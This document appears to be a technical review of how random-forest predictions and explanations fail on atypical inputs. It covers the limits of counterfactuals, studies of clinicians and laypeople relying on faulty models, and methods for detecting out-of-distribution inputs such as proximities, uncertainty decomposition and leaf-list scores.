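For an atypical input, the prediction and its explanation may both lack support from the training data. Copies centred on A resemble no training case, while the copies that LIME draws from its bins have plausible readings but no longer resemble A. When SHAP treats features as independent, it has a similar weakness because it averages over combinations of feature values that may never occur.

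### Counterfactuals without support

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. For example, the forest would have predicted a benign tumour if the marker reading had been 75. This kind of explanation seems more practical than a list of coefficients, but it can depend on the same unsupported regions.

Suppose the hospital's forest predicts readmission for an adult who is 180 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, and that few of the newborns in the training data were readmitted. The splits that separate newborns by weight also apply to tall patients, so a search that alters one feature at a time might find that lowering the weight to 4 kg changes the prediction. The forest does make this new prediction, but the counterfactual is unjustified because no comparable training case supports it. A doctor would reject this example immediately, but an unjustified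 change to two laboratory values could look reasonable.

One remedy is to choose the counterfactual from the training data, so that it is a real example. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the nearest training case whose class differs from the prediction, but that case may not be relevant. For input A, the nearest patient with a benign tumour has a marker reading below 80, so the proposed change is a drop of more than 99,900 units. Reporting that distance would at least show the doctor how far A is from the benign cases.

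### Withholding the explanation

When epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to a lack of relevant data, is high, Zhu and colleagues propose telling the user that the model lacks training for this kind of input instead of showing an ordinary explanation. When epistemic uncertainty is low, the choice of explanation depends on aleatoric uncertainty. If the classes overlap around the input, an input with a different outcome is probably close by, so the user receives a counterfactual. If the classes are well separated, the user receives feature contributions such as SHAP values.

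They tested parts of this scheme on ten tabular datasets with several measures of uncertainty. One used the disagreement between the trees of a forest, and another used the classes of nearby training cases and their distances from the input. With the neighbour-based measure, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on all ten datasets (rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.89). With the forest-based measure, the same pattern held on eight datasets, but the correlation was positive on the other two.

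Zhu and colleagues made small changes to each input and recorded how much its feature contributions (SHAP values) moved. They generally moved more where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. To see whether this relationship became clearer, the researchers then removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. With the neighbour-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, the correlation rose on eight datasets, including a wine dataset where it went from −0.31 to 0.52, and stayed the same on two. With the forest-based measure, it rose on four datasets, fell on five and stayed the same on one.

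These correlations concern the closeness and stability of explanations, and neither shows that the withheld explanations were wrong. To show that, the paper gives individual examples. In a dataset on types of glass, the test case with the highest epistemic uncertainty was an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranked highest, barium content and refractive index. In a set of handwritten digits, the counterfactual for the most uncertain image made no sense. Both examples are persuasive, but they come from the extreme end of the uncertainty ranking, so they do not show how many misleading explanations a given threshold would stop or how many useful ones it would withhold.

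The proposal also works only if the uncertainty score rises when the input is unfamiliar. A score based on disagreement between trees is low for input A, since six trees output 1.0 and four output 0.9. It is the same for a 75-year-old with a reading of 150, and much higher for an ordinary 25-year-old with that reading, because the marker trees and the age trees disagree. A rule that withheld explanations above some threshold would suppress the younger patient's explanation before A's. In the full-depth forest, all ten trees output 1.0 for A, so the score is zero and the rule would show A's explanation at any threshold. A score based on distance to the nearest training cases could detect a reading 250 times the training maximum. The choice of score therefore matters at least as much as the choice of threshold.

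## Do experts notice the error when they are shown the explanation?

People often find a faulty rule when they use explanations to inspect a model, but they are less likely to catch an error when they are deciding a single case and can see the model's prediction. For unusual inputs, the best-supported form of help is a message that points out the unusual feature. Few of these studies involved random forests, and the ones on unusual inputs ran online, mostly with laypeople, so they are only indirect evidence about how a doctor would handle input A, the 75-year-old with a marker reading of 100,000.

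### Inspecting a model for faults

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained to be bad. It was a logistic regression that used features from a neural network to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the regions that had mattered for each prediction.

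| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but all the students saw the two versions in the same order, so some may have noticed the snow simply because they looked twice. The experiment also didn't test a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would make people distrust one.

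Crowd workers without training in machine learning were also good at picking the model that worked better on new data. They compared explanations from two support vector machines, one trained on the original newsgroup posts about religion and the other on posts with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on the newsgroup test set (94.0% against 88.6%), but the second was more accurate on new web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). The workers usually picked the second after seeing explanations for at most six documents.

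Ribeiro and colleagues tested forests only with simulated users. One forest of 1,000 trees classified product reviews as positive or negative. The researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user applied the same test to LIME's surrogate instead of the forest. The user's decisions about which predictions to trust had an F1 score of about 96, where 100 means trusting exactly the right ones. A rival gradient-based method did almost as well, scoring about 94.

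A simulated user of this kind always knows which features are untrustworthy, but a real expert may not. Even with that knowledge, the simulated user would trust the prediction for input A, because the marker and age are both legitimate features and the test can only detect predictions that depend on the wrong features.

The pneumonia model in Caruana and colleagues' (2015) work on additive models also had a faulty rule, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Doctors could recognise the rule as an effect of treatment. It contradicted medical knowledge for every patient with asthma, and an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature, shows the contribution of asthma by itself. This single case doesn't show how often doctors overlook a faulty rule.

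*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a year of work with two co-authors, a doctor and a machine-learning expert from NYU Langone Medical Center. The team wanted to predict from early medication orders whether an emergency patient would be admitted. They trained several models, including a forest, but analysed a neural network. Each explanation was a set of medications whose removal changed the predicted class. Their software grouped patients with the same explanation and showed how many predictions in each group were correct.

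The network made many errors on one group of patients who had received a contrast medium, a drug that prepares patients for a scan. The team could explain these errors, because an order for the drug shows that a doctor wanted a scan but not what the scan found. They then collected a larger dataset that included final diagnoses, and the probability that the network ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one rose from 0.68 to 0.88. But the explanations now consisted almost entirely of diagnoses, and the experts knew that doctors decide on admission when they make the final diagnosis. The team preferred the weaker model because the better score came from information that arrived too late to be useful.

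The larger dataset also included patients with no recorded medication, who made up about half of it and were absent from the earlier dataset. The network predicted that all 62,776 of them would go home, but 11,394 were admitted, and the team suspected a recording error. The size of the group made the problem noticeable. A single such patient might not have attracted attention, since there would have been no medication to list in the explanation. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show what the experts would have found without explanations.

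### Diagnosing patients with a biased model

The people in these examples were looking for faults in a model. Clinicians ordinarily use a model as one of several sources of information when diagnosing a patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this situation with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

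Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that each prediction was based on. Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

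| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

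The biased model and the husky classifier both had a faulty rule, so a fault in the rule isn't enough for people to notice the error. The tasks differed in at least two ways. The students saw ten predictions together, including two revealing errors, and had to say how the classifier worked. The clinicians each saw only three biased predictions and had to make a diagnosis. The heatmaps were also harder to interpret than a highlighted patch of snow. For the age-based model, they highlighted features such as low bone density, and a clinician had to infer that the model was responding to age.

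A tabular explanation would name the feature directly, as LIME does with "age > 68". Clinicians would have one less step to interpret, but they might still accept age as a sensible reason to suspect pneumonia. The reasons given for input A are medically sound, so they would be even harder to object to.

Other medical studies found that predictions helped more than explanations did. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The review reports that they were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

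*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three groups in a study of 121 participants. One group saw how well the diagnostic model performed, another saw feature contributions, and the third saw examples. Each group correctly identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients, so feature contributions were no better than performance figures. These averages include cases in which the model was right, so they may not show differences in how people responded to its errors.

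### Unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct a model that makes a large error on an unusual input. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model explained 82% of the variation in prices on the Upper West Side of New York. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions.

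The most unusual apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. This is a rare combination of ordinary numbers, as with the patient who weighs 4 kg and is 180 cm tall. The researchers invented the apartment to exploit a weakness of the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000.

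In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its excessive prediction than those who did not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, whose actual price was known, participants who had the model's help made larger errors than those who had no model, and the errors were larger still when the coefficients were visible. The model did improve people's estimates on ordinary apartments, but they would have done even better by following it. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels gave much the same results.

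All the participants could see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, even those who saw the model's predictions without its coefficients, so displaying the raw values is not enough to make people act on them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. The bins and coefficients in LIME's display could likewise distract a doctor from a reading of 100,000, although that value may be easier to spot than an unusual number of bathrooms.

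Two differences limit the comparison with LIME. The coefficients described the whole model, whereas LIME explains one prediction at a time. They were also exact, not an approximation like LIME's, so poor fidelity cannot explain the result.

### Judging the case before seeing the prediction

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve test apartments before they learned about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, participants corrected the model's errors on the two unusual apartments about equally well whether or not they saw its coefficients.

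The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The weight measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. If someone first estimates $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.6 million and the final estimate is $1.3 million, the weight is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. On ordinary apartments, people gave about the same weight to the two-feature model with visible coefficients as to the eight-feature model whose coefficients were hidden.

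Making an estimate first may help because it requires people to look at the apartment before the model's numbers distract them. But the third experiment also changed what participants saw on the screen when they gave their final estimate. In the first two experiments, they saw their own guess of what the model would predict. In the third, they saw their own first estimate instead. People who knew the coefficients could guess the model's overly high prediction quite accurately, and this high guess may have pulled their final estimates upwards.

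The fourth experiment left out the guessing, and visible coefficients again made people less likely to correct the errors. The guess on the screen therefore can't fully explain the effect, which makes it more plausible that judging first helps. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing the model within a single experiment. For input A, judging first would at least require the doctor to read the record before the probability of 0.96 appears.

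### Pointing out what is unusual

The fourth experiment mainly tested a warning. Its 800 participants saw two invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, one of them only 350 square feet. Half the participants also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. They moved further from the model's excessive predictions than the other half did. Among those who saw the message, showing the model's coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

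The researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual, but a hospital would need a way to decide when to show the message, and some warnings would be mistaken. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect unusual cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied the same problem in online prediction tasks. Ideally, people should adjust an AI prediction more when the input is unlike the training data, because the algorithm is then more likely to be wrong. Participants who received a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs adjusted predictions for the two kinds too similarly. Their estimates were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who received only one kind.

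For example, the ten-tree forest gives the same probability, 0.64, to an ordinary 25-year-old with a marker reading of 150 and to B, a patient of the same age with a reading of 100,000. This is too low for the ordinary patient, and it is too high for B if most such extreme readings are typing errors. In that case, adjusting both predictions in the same direction would make one of them worse.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then told participants when an input's values were unlike the training data. This warning reduced the distance between participants' predictions and the best prediction by 35% on average. A message that endorsed familiar inputs reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. The messages also worked when some values were only slightly outside the training range. About half the error remained even with both messages, so a warning helps people adjust their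 predictions but doesn't give them the right answer.

A general warning may also have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warning people about AI errors and biases reduced a biased AI's influence on their decisions. But such a warning applies equally to every prediction, so it can't help a doctor distinguish input A from a 75-year-old with a reading of 150.

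### The effect of a confident prediction

A high confidence score can discourage people from making the checks that an unusual input needs. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave AI predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. A doctor might therefore underuse a forest's good predictions for ordinary patients, yet not recheck an unusual patient's record when the forest's confidence is 0.96.

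People often give AI advice too little weight, so an AI that appears more confident than it is can sometimes improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou present early evidence of this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. This makes sense when the advice is usually better than the person's own judgement. On an atypical input, where no similar cases support the forest's confidence, the same exaggeration would give people more reason to follow a bad prediction.

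Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have little information about its accuracy. People's reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt sure of the answer. If a forest agrees with a doctor about ordinary patients with high markers, the doctor might come to trust it, and then also trust its prediction for input A.

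Technical training may not prevent this. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning, and found that people at every level trusted machine-learning recommendations when they should not have. The tasks were online scenarios without real consequences, so people might be more careful at work. The study recommends giving users a small amount of relevant information instead of as much as possible, which is consistent with the apartment experiments.

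One alternative is to show a score that falls when the input is unfamiliar. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested such a score for deep-learning health models in an online study. Participants trusted predictions with a high score more, and were less willing to make a medical decision when the score was low. But reported trust does not always match behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature model without them, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely.

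## How can an unfamiliar input be detected before its probability is used?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a score that is higher for them than for ordinary inputs. Analysts can compute one from the input's values or from the leaves it reaches in the forest. Leaf-based scores usually need no second model, and some are good at finding odd combinations of values. But a score that depends only on one input's leaves cannot distinguish input A, the 75-year-old with a marker reading of 100,000, from a 75-year-old with a reading of 150, because both reach the same leaves. A check of the values themselves catches A easily.

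### Range checks

The simplest check records each feature's minimum and maximum in the training data and flags any input outside these limits. The highest marker reading in the training data is 400, so A fails with a reading 250 times as high. For a categorical feature, the check records the values that occurred and flags any others. If the hospital sent the record of a healthy 30-year-old woman to the forest trained on elderly male veterans, the record would fail on both age and sex.

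The range check passes the patient who weighs 4 kg and is 180 cm tall, because each value is within range on its own. An analyst can catch this record by adding the body mass index, which is the weight in kilograms divided by the square of the height in metres. This patient's index is 4/1.8², or about 1.2, far below that of any real patient. But this works only for combinations the analyst thought of in advance, and 25 features form 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three.

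Strict limits also cause false alarms when the training set is small. If a new patient comes from the same source as N training patients, the new patient's value for a continuous feature is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values, so it falls outside the training range with probability 2/(N + 1). For 200 training patients this is about 1%, but with 25 independent features, about 22% of ordinary patients would fail at least one check. With 20,000 training patients, about 0.25% would.

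Errors in the training data have the opposite effect. If one training record contained a mistaken marker reading of 100,000, that would become the maximum, and A would pass. Limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles are less affected by such errors but flag more genuine patients.

### Cases that share a leaf

An analyst can find unusual combinations of input values without listing them in advance by looking at how the forest groups cases. Breiman defined the proximity of two cases as the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf, so two patients who share a leaf in 400 of 500 trees have a proximity of 0.8. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) describes a common outlier score based on this measure. The raw score is high for a case whose proximities to other cases of its class are low. The analyst then subtracts the class's median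 raw score and divides by the class's mean absolute deviation, so a typical case scores about zero.

In the ten-tree forest, input A and input B, a 25-year-old with the same impossible reading, have the following proximities:

| Training patients | Number | Proximity to A | Proximity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker above 80, over 55 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Marker above 80, under 55 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
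| Marker below 80, over 55 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Marker below 80, under 55 | 90 | 0 | 0.4 |

The 90 patients who share all ten leaves with A make up most of the malignant class, so A's outlier score is about zero, as it is for a typical malignant case. B scores higher, but so does an ordinary 25-year-old with a reading of 150.

Breiman's proximity also exaggerates how well a forest separates the classes. A fully grown tree puts its training cases of different classes in different leaves, even where the separation would not hold for new cases. Rhodes and colleagues therefore proposed RF-GAP, a proximity that uses only the trees that did not train on case i:

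p(i, j) = (1/|S_i|) Σ_t c_j(t) / |M_i(t)|

S_i is the set of those trees, and for a new input it includes every tree. If case j shares a leaf with i in tree t, c_j(t) is the number of times j appears in that tree's bootstrap sample, and otherwise it is 0. |M_i(t)| is the total number of bootstrap cases in i's leaf.

Weighting the training classes by RF-GAP proximities reproduces the forest's out-of-bag predictions, which use only the trees not grown on the case being predicted. Rhodes and colleagues compared the error rates of the two methods on 19 datasets and found that they matched almost exactly. On a dataset of sonar signals, the forest's out-of-bag error was 16.9%. The error of predictions weighted by Breiman's proximities differed from this by 14.5 percentage points, because those proximities made the classes look almost perfectly separable.

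Because RF-GAP describes the forest accurately, it also shares the forest's weakness. RF-GAP's values for a new input are the averaging weights used in the earlier calculation, where each of A's 90 closest patients had a weight of 0.010. These weights always sum to 1, so an input with nothing similar in the training data gets the same total proximity as the most ordinary patient.

### Trust scores from out-of-bag errors

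Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, combine RF-GAP with out-of-bag errors to estimate how far a user can trust a prediction. The first of their two scores is

T = Σ_j w_j × (1 if the out-of-bag prediction for case j is correct, otherwise 0)

where w_j is the RF-GAP proximity between the input and training case j. If the forest misclassified training cases that carry 20% of the weight, the score is 0.8. Their other score, called conformity, compares the input's k highest proximities to one class with its k highest proximities to all other classes.

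They tested the scores on 72 datasets with accuracy-rejection curves. The analyst discards a growing share of the least trusted predictions and plots the accuracy of the rest, which should rise if the score is useful. The area under the curve summarises the result:

| Score | Average area |
|---|---|
| Conformity with RF-GAP | 0.965 |
| An earlier conformity score | 0.964 |
| Weighted out-of-bag accuracy | 0.932 |
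| Gap between the two highest class probabilities | 0.929 |
| Agreement of the trees | 0.730 |

The conformity scores did best, but the weighted out-of-bag accuracy barely improved on the forest's own probabilities. All the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, and Rhodes and colleagues justify using out-of-bag errors by assuming the same of new data.

Input A violates that assumption. The ten-tree forest classifies all 200 training patients correctly. If bootstrap versions of its trees did equally well on the patients left out of their samples, A would get the maximum trust score of 1, and so would the patient with a reading of −50. Conformity does not distinguish A from familiar inputs either. For any k up to 10, A's highest weights are 0.010 in the malignant class and 0.004 in the benign class, a ratio of 2.5, and every other possible input to this forest has the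 same ratio in favour of its predicted class.

### Remoteness and the features a forest ignores

Munson and Kegelmeyer (2012), in *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning*, averaged Breiman's proximity over each class and called an input remote if its average is low even for the closest class. For A, the average is (90 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.6)/100 = 0.96 for the malignant class and (10 × 0.4)/100 = 0.04 for the benign class. These averages equal the forest's probabilities because every leaf and every class in the example contains 100 patients. A is therefore one of the least remote inputs possible, and B, at 0.64, is more remote. In a real forest, most leaves are much smaller than the classes, so remoteness and confidence can differ.

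In one test, Munson and Kegelmeyer trained a forest to distinguish newspaper articles about the New York region from paid death notices. They left real estate articles, which made up 2.4% of the collection, out of the training half and then tried to find them in the test half. Remoteness was not enough to find them. One of the nine features was important for recognising real estate, but the forest did not use it. Munson and Kegelmeyer call this a canary feature, and they concluded that the task needed a separate model of where the training data lie.

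Canary features are a problem for every leaf-based score, because changing a feature that no tree tests cannot change the leaves that an input reaches. A forest trained only on men cannot split on sex, because the feature has a single value in its training data. The pregnant woman would therefore get the same leaf-based scores as a man with the same age and readings, but checking her sex against a list of known categories would flag her.

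A second test showed the value of remoteness. The task was to predict which files the classifier would get wrong. The training data were 18,588 program files from 2010, 44.8% of them malicious, and the test data were 16,432 files from 2011, 79.3% of them malicious. Munson and Kegelmeyer concluded that the separate model's score and a score from inside the forest were both necessary. As a simple combination, they suggest flagging a prediction if either score is high.

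### Disagreement among the trees

Shaker and Hüllermeier's 2020 method for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses the trees' outputs instead of their leaves. It rests on entropy, which for two classes and logarithms to base 2 runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely. For a forest of M trees, the three quantities are

total = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

aleatoric = −(1/M) Σ_i Σ_y p_i(y) log₂ p_i(y)

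epistemic = total − aleatoric

Here p_i(y) is tree i's probability for class y, and p(y) is the average over the trees. The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual trees. The remainder is zero if all the trees give the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. A large remainder therefore suggests that the data don't determine which tree is right.

Shaker and Hüllermeier also correct the leaf proportions for small numbers. With two classes, a leaf with n cases, n_y of them in class y, gives that class a probability of (n_y + 1)/(n + 2). For A, the six marker trees then output 101/102 = 0.990 and the four age trees output 91/102 = 0.892, with an average of 0.951. The results for A and B are as follows:

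| Input | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or a 75-year-old with a reading of 150 | 0.282 | 0.245 | 0.037 |
| B, or a 25-year-old with a reading of 150 | 0.945 | 0.245 | 0.700 |

The forest's epistemic uncertainty is nearly 19 times as high for an ordinary young patient with a high marker as for A. The high value is reasonable because the young patient's group has only ten members in the training data, but the low value for A is wrong.

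The same formula can put uncertainty in the wrong category. Suppose every tree places an input in a leaf with only two training cases, both positive. The correction sensibly lowers each tree's output from 1 to 0.75. But because the outputs are identical, the total uncertainty and its aleatoric part are both 0.81 and the epistemic part is zero, even though the uncertainty comes from a lack of data.

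Shaker and Hüllermeier's second measure avoids this error. It considers every possible probability θ of the positive class in a leaf and compares how well each one fits the leaf's cases. A class has strong support if some θ that clearly favours it also fits the data well. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two classes' supports, averaged over the trees. In a leaf with n positive cases and no negative ones, it is

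max over θ of min(θ^n, 1 − 2θ)

This gives 0.33 for a leaf with one case, 0.17 for two and practically zero for 100, so the measure detects sparse leaves. It is still practically zero for A, because each of A's leaves holds 100 patients and the formula does not include their distance from A.

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested both measures with forests of 50 trees, again by rejecting the most uncertain predictions. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose as they rejected more, and they found no systematic difference between the two measures. The test cases were a random 30% of each dataset, so the experiment shows that the measures help find errors among ordinary cases but does not show whether they recognise unfamiliar ones.

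A score that detects unfamiliar inputs well can be poor at finding misclassified cases, and vice versa. On the ERA dataset, disagreement between boosted models identified unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly but was almost useless for finding misclassified test cases. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* gives it a rejection score of 0.025, where 0 is no better than rejecting cases at random. Total uncertainty failed to identify the unfamiliar inputs but did better at finding errors, with a score of 0.154. An analyst who chooses an uncertainty measure by its accuracy-rejection curve may therefore choose a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs.

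Some researchers doubt that trees can measure epistemic uncertainty well. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) considers them unsuited to it because they extrapolate poorly by construction, and recommends its own tree-based model mainly for aleatoric uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a broader objection about models with a probability distribution over their parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model fits the data, so it shrinks as the training set grows, but inputs from other sources can still occur. The paper reports that detection became worse with more training data. The argument seems to apply to forests too. Ten million more patients with readings below 400 would make the trees more similar but provide no evidence about a reading of 100,000.

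### Unusual lists of leaves

An input may reach familiar leaves in every tree but in a combination that no training case produced. Devos, Perini and colleagues base a detector on this in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*. They list the leaf that an input reaches in each tree, in tree order.

The number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of trees, because each new tree splits regions of the feature space. Devos and colleagues trained boosted trees with a maximum depth of 5 on a California housing dataset with eight features. Six trees allowed 62,248 different lists, seven allowed 173,826 and eight allowed 385,214. The dataset has about 20,600 cases, so with eight trees, at least 94% of the possible lists never occur in it. Forests in practice often have hundreds of trees.

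The score for a new input x is the number of trees in which its leaf differs from that of the most similar training case:

score(x) = min over training cases x′ of the number of trees where x and x′ reach different leaves

The comparison includes only correctly classified training cases whose class matches the prediction for x. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) note in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* that this distance is equivalent to forest proximity. With ten trees, a score of 3 means that the closest case has a proximity of 0.7. Using the closest case instead of the class average makes the score depend less on how common a type of patient is.

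Devos and colleagues designed the score to detect evasion attacks, in which someone makes small changes to a record so that the model misclassifies it. They mixed 2,000 altered records with 2,000 normal ones on each of eight datasets. The table gives the probability that a random altered record gets a higher score than a random normal one, averaged over the datasets, for random forests:

| Detector | Attacks with low confidence | Attacks with high confidence |
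|---|---|---|
| Unusual list of leaves | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Low confidence of the forest | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Isolation forest | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The right-hand column matters more here because it covers the forest's confident wrong predictions. The leaf lists were clearly the best detector for these. The last two methods are general outlier detectors that use only the feature values. The local outlier factor is high for points in sparser regions than their neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random thresholds and treats points that separate early as outliers. It draws these thresholds between the training minimum and maximum, so it cannot distinguish a reading of 100,000 from one of 400.

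The altered records were artificial, and most differed only slightly from a real case, so the results may not carry over to rare patients. Still, this method may work well for the patient who weighs 4 kg and is 180 cm tall. Trees that test weight would often send this record to leaves full of newborns, while trees that test height would send it to leaves of adults. No training patient would have that mixture of leaves, so the score should be high.

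A scores zero because 90 training patients have the same list. The ten-tree forest has only four possible lists, and all four occur in the training data, so every input scores zero. If an analyst excluded the ten young patients with high markers from the comparison, A would still score zero, but B would score 4 because it would differ from its closest match in the four age trees.

With a large forest, many ordinary new patients will have a list that never occurred in training, so the analyst must choose a distance threshold rather than flag every new list. Training cases cannot be used to set the threshold, because each one matches itself and scores zero. The scores of ordinary patients who were not in the training data show how large a typical distance is. Scoring is fast enough for routine use, taking under 0.2 milliseconds per record on most datasets. On the largest dataset, using a random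 tenth of the training cases reduced the time by 97% and barely affected detection.

### Batches of unfamiliar inputs

*Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TOOD, a method that compares new inputs with one another instead of with the training data. For each pair of inputs in a batch, TOOD calculates the share of trees in which the two reach different leaves, then averages this share over all pairs. Ordinary inputs spread over many leaves, so the average is high. Inputs from far outside the training data tend to collect in the same outermost leaves, so the average is low. TOOD therefore detects such inputs through the unbounded leaves that keep the other scores from detecting A.

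Suppose a faulty laboratory system multiplies every marker reading by 1,000. All the readings in that day's batch are then above 80, so each of the six marker trees puts all the patients in one leaf. If half the patients are over 55, two random patients still land in different leaves of the four age trees half the time, so the average distance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In an ordinary batch it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the drop would reveal the fault.

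This example also contradicts a theorem in the paper that the distance is zero whenever the new data and the training data occupy separate regions. The faulty readings are all outside the training range, but the age trees still separate young patients from old ones. The distance would be zero only if the new inputs all fell on the same side of each threshold.

TOOD separated each of three unrelated datasets, on bank marketing, diabetes and electricity, from the other two and from random numbers, with scores between 97.4% and 100%. These tests are easy because unrelated datasets differ in many columns at once. TOOD worked about as well when Shen and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so it depends on the layout of the inputs and hardly at all on the classes.

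It becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows. For evenly distributed data in which every feature shifts by a fraction s of its range, Shen and colleagues derive an expected distance of

1 − s^(2n)

where n is the number of features, and the corresponding distance for ordinary data is close to 1. With a shift of half the range, the distance is 0.75 for one feature but 0.999999 for ten, which nobody could distinguish from normal.

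TOOD is of little use to a doctor with a single patient. If A arrives in an ordinary batch, it differs from half the patients in the marker trees and from half in the age trees, so its average distance is 0.5, like everyone else's. A batch can also have a low average distance for harmless reasons, such as coming from a ward where all the patients are old and have high markers.

### Distance checks in chemistry and ecology

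In some fields, users of predictive models already expect a statement of which inputs each model applies to. Toxicologists use models to estimate from a chemical's structure whether it is harmful. In 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". A model trained only on small organic molecules, for example, should come with a statement that it does not cover metals. The principle does not specify a method, so a developer could use anything from a range check to a distance measure.

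In 2012, the chemist Robert Sheridan proposed estimating the error of a random forest's prediction from three measurements: the molecule's similarity to the closest training molecules, the variation among the trees' predictions, and the predicted value itself. He sorted cross-validated predictions into bins by all three and recorded the typical error in each bin. A new prediction is then assigned the error of its bin. He found that the three together distinguished accurate from inaccurate predictions much better than any one of them did. This method would handle A well. The trees' predictions for A vary little, which suggests a small error, but A's similarity to the training cases is extremely low. The bin for that combination would be empty, which would be a clear warning.

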